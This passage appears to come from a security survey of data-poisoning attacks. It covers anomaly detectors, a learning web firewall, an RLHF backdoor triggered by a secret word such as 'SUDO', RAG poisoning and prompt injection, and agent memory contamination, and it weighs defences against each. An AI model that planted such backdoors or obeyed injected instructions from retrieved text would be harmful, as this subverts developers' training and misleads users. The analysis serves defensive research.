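The figure of 300 assumes that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker sends only 10% of it and the detector keeps learning from the rest, the clean points pull the average back, and on average it settles only about 0.11 from where it started. To hold it at a distance of 3, the attacker would have to send 75% of the traffic. A detector that has moved this far would also reject much of the legitimate traffic, so an operator could stop the learning when false alarms become too frequent. Kloft and Laskov prove that limiting the attacker's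 share of traffic or the false alarms can cap the attacker's gains, and their experiments with real web traffic agreed with the theory.

### A firewall that learns what to allow

Attacks on a system that keeps learning do not always cause false alarms that would warn the operator. *WAPP* (2026) examines a firewall that learns from live traffic what people normally type into each field of a website, then blocks everything else. The researchers used simulated traffic and test applications, including a deliberately insecure website for security training. They assumed the poisoned requests had already passed the site's existing firewall.

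After learning from 990 clean requests, the firewall blocked all ten attack strings in the site's username field. When about two of the requests (0.2%) were poisoned, it let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% it let through half, and at 1% all of them. It blocked none of the legitimate usernames in the main test, so monitoring for false alarms would not have revealed the poisoning.

This attack takes far less poison than the one on the anomaly detector. The detector averages each new point with all the others, but the unfiltered firewall seems to permit any character it has seen. Clean usernames don't contain the unusual characters an attack needs, so adding more of them wouldn't cancel out the poisoned ones. Backdoors also benefit from a lack of clean data that contradicts the poison.

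The proposed defence permits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values the firewall has seen. If the firewall has seen 990 clean requests without that character, an attacker would have to send 8,910 requests containing it to get it permitted. Other checks include requiring at least 50 different internet addresses and traffic spread over at least 12 hours. On a separate dataset, in which 116 of 1,196 requests were poisoned, the checks together raised a score for resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. The score combines the share of attacks that get through with the share of rules that let at least one through. The 90% rule contributed the most to the increase.

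With the default version of the defence, however, the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames, and every legitimate entry in a comment field on another test site. Comments are a problem even without poisoning, because legitimate users type the same punctuation as attackers. The defence therefore keeps poison out but makes some fields unusable unless an operator sets their permitted characters by hand.

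### Feedback on a language model's answers

Chatbot developers also use a model's outputs in further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the model's answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests that end with a secret word, such as "SUDO", and always picks the more harmful answer. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can later add it to any harmful request and get an answer the chatbot would otherwise refuse.

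Poisoning just 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the harmless answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. Without the word, accuracy stayed normal even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned, so the usual checks would not detect the attack.

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons, roughly 5% of the total, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The annotator doesn't write or judge the chatbot's answers in the last stage of training, so the annotator has to rely on the chatbot producing harmful answers to prompts with the secret word and on the reward model scoring them highly. The 5% figure is for a developer who reuses the annotators' prompts in this stage. Fewer poisoned comparisons were enough when the developer trained for longer or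 the attacker targeted only one topic, such as murder.

One annotator among hundreds is unlikely to supply 5% of the data, though a group working together might. It is also unclear whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr varied the share within a single dataset, so their results can't show which one matters. If feedback behaves like the pretraining text in the 250-document study, an attack on a company with far more comparisons would need less than 5% of the data.

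This is data injection because the annotator adds examples, but they control only part of each one. They write the prompt and choose between answers that the model generates. The attack is therefore weaker than poisoning a dataset of example conversations, where an attacker could write the harmful answers directly.

### Stored text that a fixed model reads

Some systems can learn new facts without changing any parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database for documents similar to the user's question and puts the best matches into a language model's prompt. An attacker who can add documents must make them similar enough to a question for the program to find them, and convincing enough for the model to repeat their claims.

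Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) review several such attacks in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*. PoisonedRAG, the best known, succeeded almost every time against undefended systems by adding a few documents. A later attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one document per question. A large database offers little protection, because the attacker's documents only have to outrank the others for the targeted question.

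Vassilev and colleagues classify PoisonedRAG as a test-time attack rather than as poisoning, and list it under indirect prompt injection. The model's parameters don't change, and the malicious text reaches it as part of a prompt. Deleting the malicious document also ends the attack at once, whereas deleting a poisoned training example has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

On the other hand, the document stays in the database and affects every user whose question retrieves it, much as a poisoned training example affects everyone who uses the model. The nearest-neighbour classifier strengthens this argument because it has no parameters apart from its stored examples, so adding a record to its store is data injection in the strictest sense. Apurba and colleagues test a similar system, which retrieves the records of past network traffic most similar to some new traffic. A language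 model, instead of a vote among the nearest examples, then uses those records and their labels to decide whether the new traffic is an attack. The stored records do much the same job in both systems.

If "the model" means the language model, Vassilev and colleagues are right, and this fits the usual definition of training as the period that produces the parameters. If it means the whole system, the database is part of the model and adding to it is injection. Under either definition, a defender also needs to know how long the attacker's text will remain available and who will read it. A threat model should state these separately, because "resource control", the capability Vassilev and colleagues assign to these attacks, covers both a web page that an assistant reads once and a database that a company uses for years.

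For stored text, defenders can use methods from both phases. Before a document enters the database, they can check who wrote it and inspect it, as with training data. They can check it again when the system retrieves it, which also lets them apply new checks to old documents. Apurba and colleagues check records at retrieval to defend against an attacker who adds records of real attacks labelled as harmless. Their defence compares each retrieved record with typical records of every class and ranks it lower if its label doesn't fit.

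With 1% of the records poisoned, the defended system performed as well as the undefended one did on clean data. With 30% poisoned, it recovered 57% of that performance. But even on clean data, the detector scored only 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for a conventional classifier on the same traffic, so these results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform in a system good enough to use.

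Retrieving several documents helps against a different attack, in which a retrieved document contains instructions to the model. These instructions changed the system's answer in 35% to 55% of cases when the system read a single document, and in 0.6% to 2.4% when it read several. An attacker who can add enough documents to fill all the retrieved results would presumably regain much of the higher success rate.

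An agent's memory raises the same question, except that the agent writes the stored data itself. If an agent reads an email with hidden instructions and saves nothing, the attack is ordinary prompt injection. If it saves a note based on the email, the note can influence tasks weeks later. By controlling one test input, the attacker has added a lasting entry to a store they can't access directly, much as the sender of network traffic does with the anomaly detector. If a developer later fine-tunes a model on such notes, they become training data by any definition.

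The best time to check is therefore when the agent decides what to save, because after that it is no longer clear that the information came from a stranger's email. Once the agent has saved the note, deleting the email no longer helps, and the developer has to find the note and any later notes the agent based on it.
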